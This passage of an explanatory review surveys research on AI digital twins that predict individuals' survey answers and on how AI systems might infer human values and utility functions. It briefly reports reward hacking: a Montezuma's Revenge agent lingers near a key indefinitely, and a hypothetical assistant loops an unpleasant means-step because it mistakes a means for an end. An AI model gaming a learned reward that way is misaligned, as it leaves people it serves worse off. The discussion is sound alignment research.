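In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited the people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and 1,784 did. Each person's twin, GPT-4.1 given that person's full record, answered the same questions. The researchers compared people and twins on 164 outcomes, then repeated the comparison with twins given less information about each person.

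| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Most of the model's improvement over random answers came from its general knowledge of how people respond. Giving it the person's full record raised accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no personal information, and the difference in accuracy between the full record and 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

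The correlations show whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers. The long record helps more by this measure, but its correlation of 0.20 is still low: someone in the upper half on a question has about a 56% chance of having a twin in the upper half. Even the model with no personal information reached 0.08, because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the version affected people's answers and the model's in similar ways.

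Random error in people's answers cannot explain such a low figure. If the answers had a reliability of 0.5, a perfect twin's predictions would still correlate with them at √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

The twins' answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to the real person's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's answers, by 0.175 from the model's answers when given no personal information, and by 0.132 from its answers when given demographics. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

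Some of the twins' errors were systematic. The twins gave near-perfect answers to factual questions that many people got wrong, even though their records included the person's results on 85 questions about cognitive ability. Their answers also expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than those of the people they represented. Such a twin may combine a person's reported wants with a planner more competent than the person's own. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views.

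Peng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1, whose correlation rose to 0.23 when they turned off the randomness in its answers. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well, so the record's length does not seem to limit the twins' performance.

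### How accuracy can hide individual differences

A program can score well without knowing anything about the people it describes. In an invented example, three people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and the program predicts the same typical answers for each person.

| Statement | Karin | Luis | Sam | Program's answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would return a lost wallet | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
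| I enjoy big parties | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| I would lie to get a refund | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The program is off by 8 points over nine answers, or 0.89 points per answer. Its accuracy is 1 − 0.89/6 = 0.85.

If we correlate the program's answers with each person's across the three statements, we get 0.93 for Karin, 1.00 for Luis and 0.87 for Sam. These correlations are high because all three people, like almost anyone else, would sooner return a wallet than lie for a refund. If we instead take one statement at a time and correlate across the three people, the program scores 0 each time, because it gives the same answer for every person and Peng and colleagues count the correlation in such cases as 0.

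They point out that Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation partly because they calculated it across questions for each person. A correlation across questions has some value for modelling a utility function, since a utility function ranks outcomes for one person. The program would get much of Karin's ranking right, but it would do so using knowledge of people in general, and it would be wrong about parties, where she differs most from Sam.

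The example also shows that a person's record can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. If the program answered 1, 3 and 4 on the party question, its errors would still total 4 points, as they did when it answered 4 for everyone. But the correlation across people would be 0.98, because the program would now put the three people in the right order.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that many models that predict personality questionnaire scores from samples of a person's writing had a low average error because they stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

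### Questions that resemble the old ones

Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run since 1984, and tested them on 183 questions randomly held back from the 2023 survey. The open model Qwen 3 had the best correlation across people, at 0.59, and Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, at 0.788. Personal information also helped more. For Qwen 3 in one set-up, the full record raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over no personal information, while Peng and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points.

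This is consistent with the earlier result, because the two tests measure different things. Questions held back at random often resemble questions in the part of the survey that the twin was given. Many of the 183 also concerned people's circumstances, such as their housing, income, jobs and migration history, and only about seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. A twin given the fact that someone rents a small flat can predict their household equipment well, but it may be no better than anyone else at predicting what the person thinks about hiring algorithms.

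*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on tasks that varied in how closely they related to what the model knew about a person. One task was to predict a person's answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire with five options per item. Claude Opus 5 predicted 31% of answers correctly from demographics alone, but 49% when it could see the person's answers to all the other items. Personality questionnaires measure each trait with several differently worded items, so the other answers are unusually informative.

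Other tasks involved economic games with moves from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 was off by 17.7 points on average when it predicted a person's next move from earlier rounds of the same game, and by 25.8 when it predicted their first move from their play in other games. The best of the 20 models was off by 24.8 when predicting first moves. If moves were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25. The real moves may not have been spread evenly, but the comparison suggests that seeing a person's play in other games helped the models little.

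### Predicting populations and predicting people

For some purposes, a model only has to predict a total, such as how many people will buy a product at a given price. If the predictions were shuffled among those people, the total would not change, but the predictions would become useless to an assistant that serves one user.

Wang and colleagues found that twins can reproduce an average effect fairly well without predicting individual people's answers. They compared people's answers with those of the original twins in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, in which two groups had seen different versions of a question. One experiment described the same options to one group as gains and to the other as losses. The wording shifted people's average answer by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins'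 was 0.003.

The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average shifted in the opposite direction from people's. In the experiment based on Allais's lotteries, every twin gave the same answer in both versions, while people's choices differed between versions by about half a standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues then asked how many human participants the twins could replace. Answers from unlimited twins can remove a share of the statistical uncertainty about equal to the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.26 removes 0.26² = 6.8%. A study that had recruited 90% of its planned participants would need the twins to remove 10%, which requires a correlation of √0.1 = 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached 0.32.

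Noise in people's answers can explain only part of this. Behavioural tasks about risk have a reliability of only 0.25, but even on those a perfect twin would reach a correlation of 0.5.

The twins might also have lacked relevant information, since a personality questionnaire is a poor guide to how someone will react to a particular wording. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the models had a clearly relevant fact about each person, their political party. American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22, against 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. Longer descriptions of each person helped some models match the human averages but made others worse at it.

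Training on human behaviour also seems to help more with predicting populations than individuals. Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers. The models' predictions of how answers were distributed in a population improved by 46% to 63%, and their predictions for individuals improved by 4.0% to 12.3%. The two ranges come from different measures, so they are not strictly comparable. A large gap is still unsurprising, because a model can learn what the population does from everyone's data, but only a new person's own data can show how that person differs.

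*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested many models on Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. Giving the models information about a participant did not improve their predictions of that participant's behaviour. The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant made its predictions less like human behaviour, in models of every size and family tested. A more capable assistant may therefore not be better at simulating a particular person.

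### Training on one person's choices in several tasks

Most twins run on models that were not trained to predict behaviour. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025, was an early attempt to improve on them. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. This training made it better at predicting the choices of people it had not seen, and it could also handle some new experiments.

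However, Centaur's training data did not link one person's behaviour across experiments. Centaur could learn how people in general behave in a gambling task and in a bargaining task, but not whether bold gamblers are also tough bargainers. In the *BehaviorBench* comparison, it ranked second of the 20 models at predicting populations and eighteenth at predicting individuals.

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected the missing kind of data. The public version of their dataset contains 261,551 decisions by 591 people in 12 tasks of four types:

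- Bandit tasks, in which people learn by trial and error which options pay best.
- Tradeoff tasks, in which they weigh reward against risk or delay.
- Structure tasks, in which they sort objects or estimate quantities.
- Social tasks, in which they share money or cooperate.

Each participant did the three tasks of two randomly chosen types. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Centaur's data and then on their own. The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, takes a description of one task, a transcript of what a person did in it and a description of a target task, and predicts the person's decisions in the target task.

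The researchers tested whether Cross-Centaur uses a person's transcript by replacing it with another person's or removing it. They measured the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what people did. The table converts this into a typical probability (a geometric mean) for people who were not in the training data.

| Type of target task | Person's own transcript | Another person's transcript | No transcript |
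|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Tradeoff | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Structure | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Social | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

The difference between the first two columns is the best evidence here that individual tendencies carry over, because another person's transcript gives the model the same general information about the task. Predictions were better with the person's own transcript for every type of task, but by only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The largest gain was in tradeoff tasks, even though psychologists have found only weak correlations between different tests of risk appetite. A model that reads every decision may detect tendencies that a single score for each test doesn't show.

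These figures combine transcripts of similar tasks with transcripts of very different ones. To compare the two, the researchers trained small networks to read people's tendencies, such as their appetite for risk, from Cross-Centaur's internal state. For tradeoff tasks, the networks' accuracy was 0.75 when the transcript came from another tradeoff task, but 0.48 when it came from a different type of task. For the other three types, the source of the transcript made much less difference.

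Cross-Centaur also beat the retrained version of Centaur in nearly every comparison, but this is weaker evidence of transfer between tasks. Cross-Centaur had been trained on other people's data from the target tasks, so it may have learned how people usually behave in them. When the researchers left a task out of its training altogether, its advantage shrank. It was slightly better than Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks and slightly worse on three. One of the three was a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, where its typical probability was 59.5%, compared with 60.4% for Centaur.

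The method could probably do better with more data and a larger model. Few datasets follow the same people through several tasks, and this one has only 591 people, compared with the 60,000 in Centaur's training data.

### Chiron and the meaning of a new domain

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Chiron, on far more varied data from questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and published experiments. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Chiron learns to estimate 109 psychological traits, such as conscientiousness, from a person's record and to predict answers missing from that record.

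Ye and colleagues tested it on 29 datasets, mostly questionnaires, against GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the untrained Qwen model. All received the same records.

| Test | Chiron | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 domains | 50.4% correct | 38.2–41.8% |
| New people in the 25 domains used for prediction training | 52.2% | 38.9–42.5% |
| Four domains left out of prediction training | 39.1% | 31.2–37.0% |

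Chiron beat the best other model by almost 10 percentage points in the domains it was trained on, but by only about 2 points in the four others. Much of its gain from training therefore seems to come from learning particular questionnaires and how people tend to answer them.

The four domains left out of Chiron's prediction training did not require it to predict a person's behaviour in a new context, because the person's record came from the same questionnaire as the questions to predict. For example, Chiron was given some of a person's answers to a test of vocational interests and had to predict the others. Three of the four questionnaires also appear in the data for Chiron's other task, measuring traits, so they may not have been entirely new to it.

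Ye and colleagues used an invented person to come closer to testing transfer between contexts. They changed three of the person's habits, in scheduling, finances and organising work, from disorganised to organised. Chiron's estimate of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records rose steadily from 2.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, while the untrained model's estimate jumped from one end of the scale to the other. Chiron's pattern is sensible, but no real person's answers were available to check it against, and some people who keep tidy accounts at home would hate to do it for a living.

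The general-purpose models did surprisingly little better than the untrained Qwen model. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly predicted 39% to 42% of answers across the 29 domains, compared with 38% for Qwen. Greater general ability has so far brought only small gains in predicting individuals, though newer models may do better.

### Finding the answers that matter

Two main explanations could account for why so little carries over. People's tendencies may be specific to each situation, in which case even a perfect model could not predict one from another. Or the record may contain useful evidence that the models fail to find or use. A person's own transcript helped only a little in *Cross-Centaur*, which fits the first explanation because the researchers trained the model for this purpose. The second explanation fits the finding that the twins' answers stay close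 to a generic answer.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, found some support for the second explanation in the purchase questions from Twin-2K-500. These are closer to a utility function than most survey questions, because the person has to decide whether a product is worth its price. Given a person's whole survey record except the test questions, GPT-5.4-nano correctly predicted 57% of the purchase decisions in one wave and 56% in the other. Given the same record, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B did not consistently do better.

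Deng and colleagues then used a program to search for the parts of the record that helped predict purchases. A language model proposed six tendencies that might affect purchases, and the program tested each one on 20 people and 20 products. It kept two, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and estimated them from a person's answers to seven survey questions. It also wrote a rule for when each tendency should affect a prediction. With only this information, GPT-5.4-nano correctly predicted 62% and 63% of decisions by 30 other people about 20 other products.

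Seven well-chosen answers were thus more useful than the whole record. But participants gave the same answer in both waves 85% of the time, so most of the consistency in their decisions remained unexplained. The method has also been shown to work only for new people and products within one task, and it needed other people's purchase decisions to find which answers mattered.

One of the items was a box of 30 juice pouches for $9.43. The seven answers indicate whether someone has trouble limiting their spending and whether they avoid common brands, but not whether anyone in their household drinks juice.

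## Inferring values about outcomes a person has never faced

Researchers can check a digital twin's answers only on questions that the real person has answered. But people care about a vast number of outcomes that no survey will ask about and that they will never act on. Almost nobody wants a scorpion in their bedroom, for example, but few people have ever shown this by running away from one.

The example comes from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a philosophy paper that calls the difficulty of predicting such values the value generalisation problem. A system could correctly learn every value a person had ever expressed and still not know their other values, because many utility functions match the expressed values but differ on all other outcomes.

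### When data from other people run out

The problem grows as a system becomes able to cause a wider range of outcomes. A program that only chooses the next song needs to model how its user values songs, but a system that could introduce new technologies or cause a disaster would need to model how people value outcomes that have never occurred.

Spotify can predict whether a listener will enjoy an unfamiliar band because people with similar tastes have already played its music. De Font-Reaulx gives two reasons why this method won't always work. Some outcomes depend so much on one person's circumstances that other people's reactions are poor evidence, as when someone is deciding whether to invite an estranged brother to a wedding. Other outcomes are unprecedented, so nobody has reacted to them yet.

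People nevertheless make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values health and a scorpion would threaten it.

### Values that serve other values

De Font-Reaulx's solution generalises from this example. People want many things because of what those things lead to, so an observer who knows some of a person's values can work out others. The value of an outcome o is

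V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person wants o for its own sake, and x₁ to xₙ are other outcomes that o makes more or less likely. Each impact is the expected value of x or its absence if o happens, minus the same figure if o does not happen:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

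The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what o would cause.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination would cut her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is 0.05 × (−100) = −5 with the vaccine and 0.20 × (−100) = −20 without it, so vaccination is worth −5 − (−20) = +15 to her. If she also values getting an injection at −2, the total is +13. If she is already immune, the vaccine doesn't change her risk, so the total is −2.

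The same calculation works for an outcome she has never faced. If she values a painful sting at −80 and thinks a scorpion in her bedroom would raise tonight's chance of being stung from 0% to 10%, the scorpion is worth −8 to her. The modeller has to avoid counting the same harm twice. For instance, if the −100 for flu already includes the fever it causes, the modeller should not add fever as a separate effect of skipping the vaccine.

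If 1,000 outcomes matter to Miriam only through their effects on ten basic values, a modeller has to learn ten values instead of 1,000, which could save a lot of data. The modeller also needs to know her beliefs about up to 10,000 links between outcomes and values, but most of those beliefs are common knowledge, such as that scorpions sting.

An ordinary utility function would list +15 for vaccination and −100 for flu without recording that the first depends on the second. An assistant that had learned only those two numbers would still recommend the vaccine after Miriam became immune.

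### Mistaking a means for an end

That error can be more serious when the assistant mistakes a means to a person's goal for a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces the problem with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, her assistant should cook them more often. If she prefers ice cream but chose vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

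They show how badly a wrong guess can turn out with a simple environment in which the goal is valuable but hard to return to. Suppose a person waits 15 days on average for an opportunity, spends one day on an unpleasant step worth −1, and then enjoys one day worth 20 before the wait begins again. The person averages (−1 + 20)/17 = 1.12 a day. An assistant sees the person take the unpleasant step every time and wrongly infers that the step is worth +2. It calculates that repeating the step forever would yield 2 a day, while completing the cycle would yield only (2 + 20)/17 = 1.29. It therefore keeps repeating the step, and the person gets −1 every day, the worst average possible in this environment.

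Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even slightly mixing means with ends leads to the worst outcome, provided the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They do not prove this for other environments, but they point to a similar failure in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. A program trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because the function rewarded it for being close to the key.

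### False beliefs

An observer who gets Miriam's beliefs wrong will also get her values wrong, because the formula uses her beliefs. Suppose the observer knows only that vaccination is worth +15 to her. Flu is then worth −100 to her if she thinks vaccination lowers her risk by 15 percentage points, but −300 if she thinks it lowers her risk by only 5.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, offer a way to separate what a person wants from what they believe in some settings. In their example, a person compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip where it moves left. A program that assumes the person knows how the grid works would infer that they like the left-hand side.

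Their remedy is to score each clip by the rewards earned during it plus the rewards the person expects to follow from where it ends. Two clips that end in the same place have the same expected future, so a preference between them depends only on how the person values what happened on the way. Experimenters can then compare clips with different endings to infer what the person expects to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the person's goals even if their beliefs are false. The proof assumes that the goals can be written as a reward function and that the person judges every clip by the same consistent beliefs about the future. The method is also hard to apply outside an experiment, because few real decisions come as clips that an experimenter can choose, and Miriam could not be shown enough versions of her own life to infer her values this way.

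Even an observer who knows Miriam's beliefs has to decide how to treat the false ones. If she thinks the vaccine would raise her risk of flu from 20% to 30%, the vaccine is worth −10 to her, though it would be worth +15 if she knew the facts. The observer can use the first number to predict her choice, but the second may be the better guide to what would help her. De Font-Reaulx raises the same question about someone who smokes only because they believe smoking is harmless, and leaves it open.

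### Different reasons for the same choice

Different sets of values can fit the same choices. Miriam might get vaccinated to avoid being ill herself or to protect her elderly father. Either reason could make the vaccine worth +15 to her, and she would make the same appointment every autumn. But the two reasons lead to different predictions about a new pill that prevents symptoms without stopping her from infecting others. The pill would be valuable to her if she wants to avoid being ill, but nearly worthless if she wants to protect her father.

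*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tested how language models deal with this kind of ambiguity. In its opening example, a patient always chooses doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, and all of those doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values being informed or just likes family doctors. In the experiments, a model saw up to 40 choices in which a user's preferred value always came with the same superficial feature, such as formal language. It then had to predict whether the user would choose an option with the value or one with the feature.

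Nine models predicted the option with the underlying value only 30% of the time, and 33% when the researchers told them to go by that value. Showing them more choices made almost no difference, which makes sense because every choice fitted both explanations equally well.

A low score is not necessarily a mistake, since nothing in the choices showed which explanation was right. The explicit instruction removed that ambiguity, but the models still did worse than chance. They did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options represented, so their main difficulty seems to have been inferring the value from the choices. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

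*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) used less artificial conversations. Each of its 100 invented users had ten preferences that came up in conversation and three others that could be inferred from the same reasons. For example, someone who wants cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics might also want eco-friendly cleaning products. All seven models, including GPT-5, gave less suitable answers about the inferred preferences than about the original ones. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped, so part of the problem was that the models did not use those preferences unless prompted.

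A language model invented these users, including the preferences that supposedly follow from their other preferences. A real person may buy cruelty-free lipstick and ordinary bleach, perhaps because they care about animals but not about rivers, or because they have never thought about bleach. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that invented users may not capture how unpredictable real people are.

### Values that serve nothing else

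People eventually run out of reasons for wanting something. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. Hatred of pain belongs in r(o), which the formula cannot predict for a new outcome.

Suppose a company offers Miriam a program that imitates her late mother's voice. A modeller could estimate what it would cost her and how much it might comfort her. But she might also find the imitation precious or repugnant in itself, and her feelings about flu and scorpions wouldn't help the modeller predict which.

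The method works best where the effects on known values are so large that r(o) hardly matters. These cases include the catastrophes that most concern De Font-Reaulx. For example, we can predict without asking Miriam that she doesn't want a new kind of disaster to kill everyone she knows. However, such predictions rely on values that nearly everyone shares. The inference about Macron's cousin would work equally well for almost any other stranger, so we learn very little about the cousin from it.

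### Values in different contexts

The proposal also assumes that a value learned in one setting keeps its weight in another. *Data for IRL* instead assumes that each context has its own reward function. A program would then need data from every context, or at least from enough of them to learn to adapt quickly to a new one. In the comments on the post, Erik doubted that this was a crucial obstacle, and was more worried that people plan badly and don't know everything an AI system knows.

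Erik seems to be right about some cases, including the post's own contrast between debates about Covid-19 and nuclear disarmament. Freedom may come up only in the Covid debate because only Covid measures restrict where people can go, and the formula allows for that. The formula fails if a speaker gives safety twice the weight of freedom in one debate and half the weight in the other. To predict the weights in a third debate, the modeller then has to find out what caused the change.

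### Armstrong's plan to assemble a utility function

Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour does not reveal values, later set out a plan for building a person's utility function from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples include the wish to be rich rather than poor and the fear of being mugged in a particular alley. Partial preferences exist in the person's mental models, so the plan relies on more than behaviour. Armstrong accepts that counting them as the person's preferences is still a normative assumption.

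The plan has four main steps:

1. Collect partial preferences, including ones the person would express if asked a short hypothetical question, and record how strong each one is. The questions must be brief enough not to put new ideas into the person's head.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to all situations. The fear of the alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
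3. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up according to their strength.
4. Adjust the weights to reflect what the person wants to want. A wish to be more generous, for instance, would increase the weight of generous preferences.

Armstrong would remove or correct preferences that rest on factual errors. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, their utility function would include happiness and respect but not dating that person. This answers the question that De Font-Reaulx leaves open, though people may resent a system that overrules their choices for this reason.

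The main objection is that the result depends on how the designer combines the person's preferences. Suppose someone wants to be both a devoted friend and a great scientist. One job scores 10 for friendship and 0 for science, and another scores 4 for each. If the designer adds the scores, the first job wins by 10 to 8. If the designer uses only the lower of each job's two scores, the second wins by 4 to 0. Armstrong suggests adding most preferences but considers something close to the lower-score rule for preferences about what kind of person to be. The person may have no view on which rule is right, and there is no finished utility function in their head to check the answer against.

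Armstrong acknowledges this freedom and aims for an adequate result rather than a uniquely correct one. He hopes that any reasonable method would include strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, and that these would outweigh a bad extrapolation from narrower ones. For example, a system that had learned that people dislike pain should not abolish human contact to spare them heartbreak, because they also dread loneliness. This is plausible for disasters that anyone would recognise, but it doesn't settle questions such as which job to recommend to someone.

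Applying a preference to a new situation can also require knowledge that nobody has. For example, someone may value happy conscious experiences, but there is no agreed way to tell whether an unfamiliar kind of machine has them. Armstrong accepts that standard machine learning could not yet resolve such a case. By contrast, a preference for "natural" products may break down into preferences for healthy, traditional and non-polluting ones, which are easier to apply to new products.

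The plan also describes a person at one moment or over a short period. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that such a snapshot may misrepresent the person's longer-term commitments, because people's preferences change and form partly through their interactions with AI systems.

### Values that people cannot compare

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a utility function is the wrong target even for a system that could infer one perfectly. One reason it gives is that some values may be incomparable. It describes a person who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either option is better, and may not find them equally good.

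Being torn between staying in one country and moving to another is different from valuing the two options equally. If the options had exactly the same utility, an extra $10 a year for staying would decide it, but most people who were torn would still be torn. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because if staying and leaving have equal utility and $10 adds any, staying with the bonus must have higher utility than leaving.

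*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between incomparable options can look irrational to a system that learns from the choices. The person may pick at random, and so reverse their choice when asked again. Suppose someone can't compare two countries and chooses each half the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices would treat the countries as equally good. If the choices were still evenly split after a cash bonus was added to one country, the model would imply that the person didn't care about money. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the comparisons companies use to train chatbots usually give people no way to say that they can't compare two answers.

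Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences leave out people's reasons, which a system needs to predict what they would want in new situations. De Font-Reaulx raises the same objection to utility functions, but still measures every value on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, such as freedom or security, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and then acts. The second stage can leave some options unranked.

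### Following the standards of a role

If a person's preferences are incomplete and depend on context, a system cannot simply maximise them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, so it would not assume that preferences from one context apply in another. It would give relevant information to the person deciding whether to emigrate, without pretending to know which country is better, and it would refuse to harm others on a user's behalf.

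They argue that chatbot training already works somewhat like this. Raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which answer they want for themselves. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a shared standard.

The proposal reduces the problem of prediction but doesn't remove it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to find out what its user's values are in order to respect them. The standards also have to cover unprecedented situations, where people may disagree about what a good assistant would do. But an assistant following such standards can ask a question or leave a decision to its user, so it can serve Miriam without first working out how much she would value the imitation of her mother's voice.

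### Utility functions as approximations

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions have the important advantage of being compact. Unlike a list of comparisons, a utility function built from a few features also applies to new combinations of those features. Armstrong adds that utility functions transfer easily from one situation to another, and that preferences that do not fit a utility function tend to be less stable in a system that can modify itself.

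The approximation is also good in many everyday settings. Grocery shoppers readily trade quality against price, and travellers trade time against comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a utility function reasonable in such cases, especially for a system that can affect little beyond the task. If a travel program slightly overestimates how much its user dislikes changing trains, the user gets a slower journey.

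Incomparable values can still be represented with numbers. One alternative Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention is to assign each option a range instead of a single number. Suppose the poor democracy has a range of 30 to 80, the secure country without political freedom 40 to 70, and a third country with neither freedom nor security 0 to 10. The first two ranges overlap, so an assistant would leave that choice to the user. The assistant could still rule out the third country, whose highest value is below the lowest value of either of the others.
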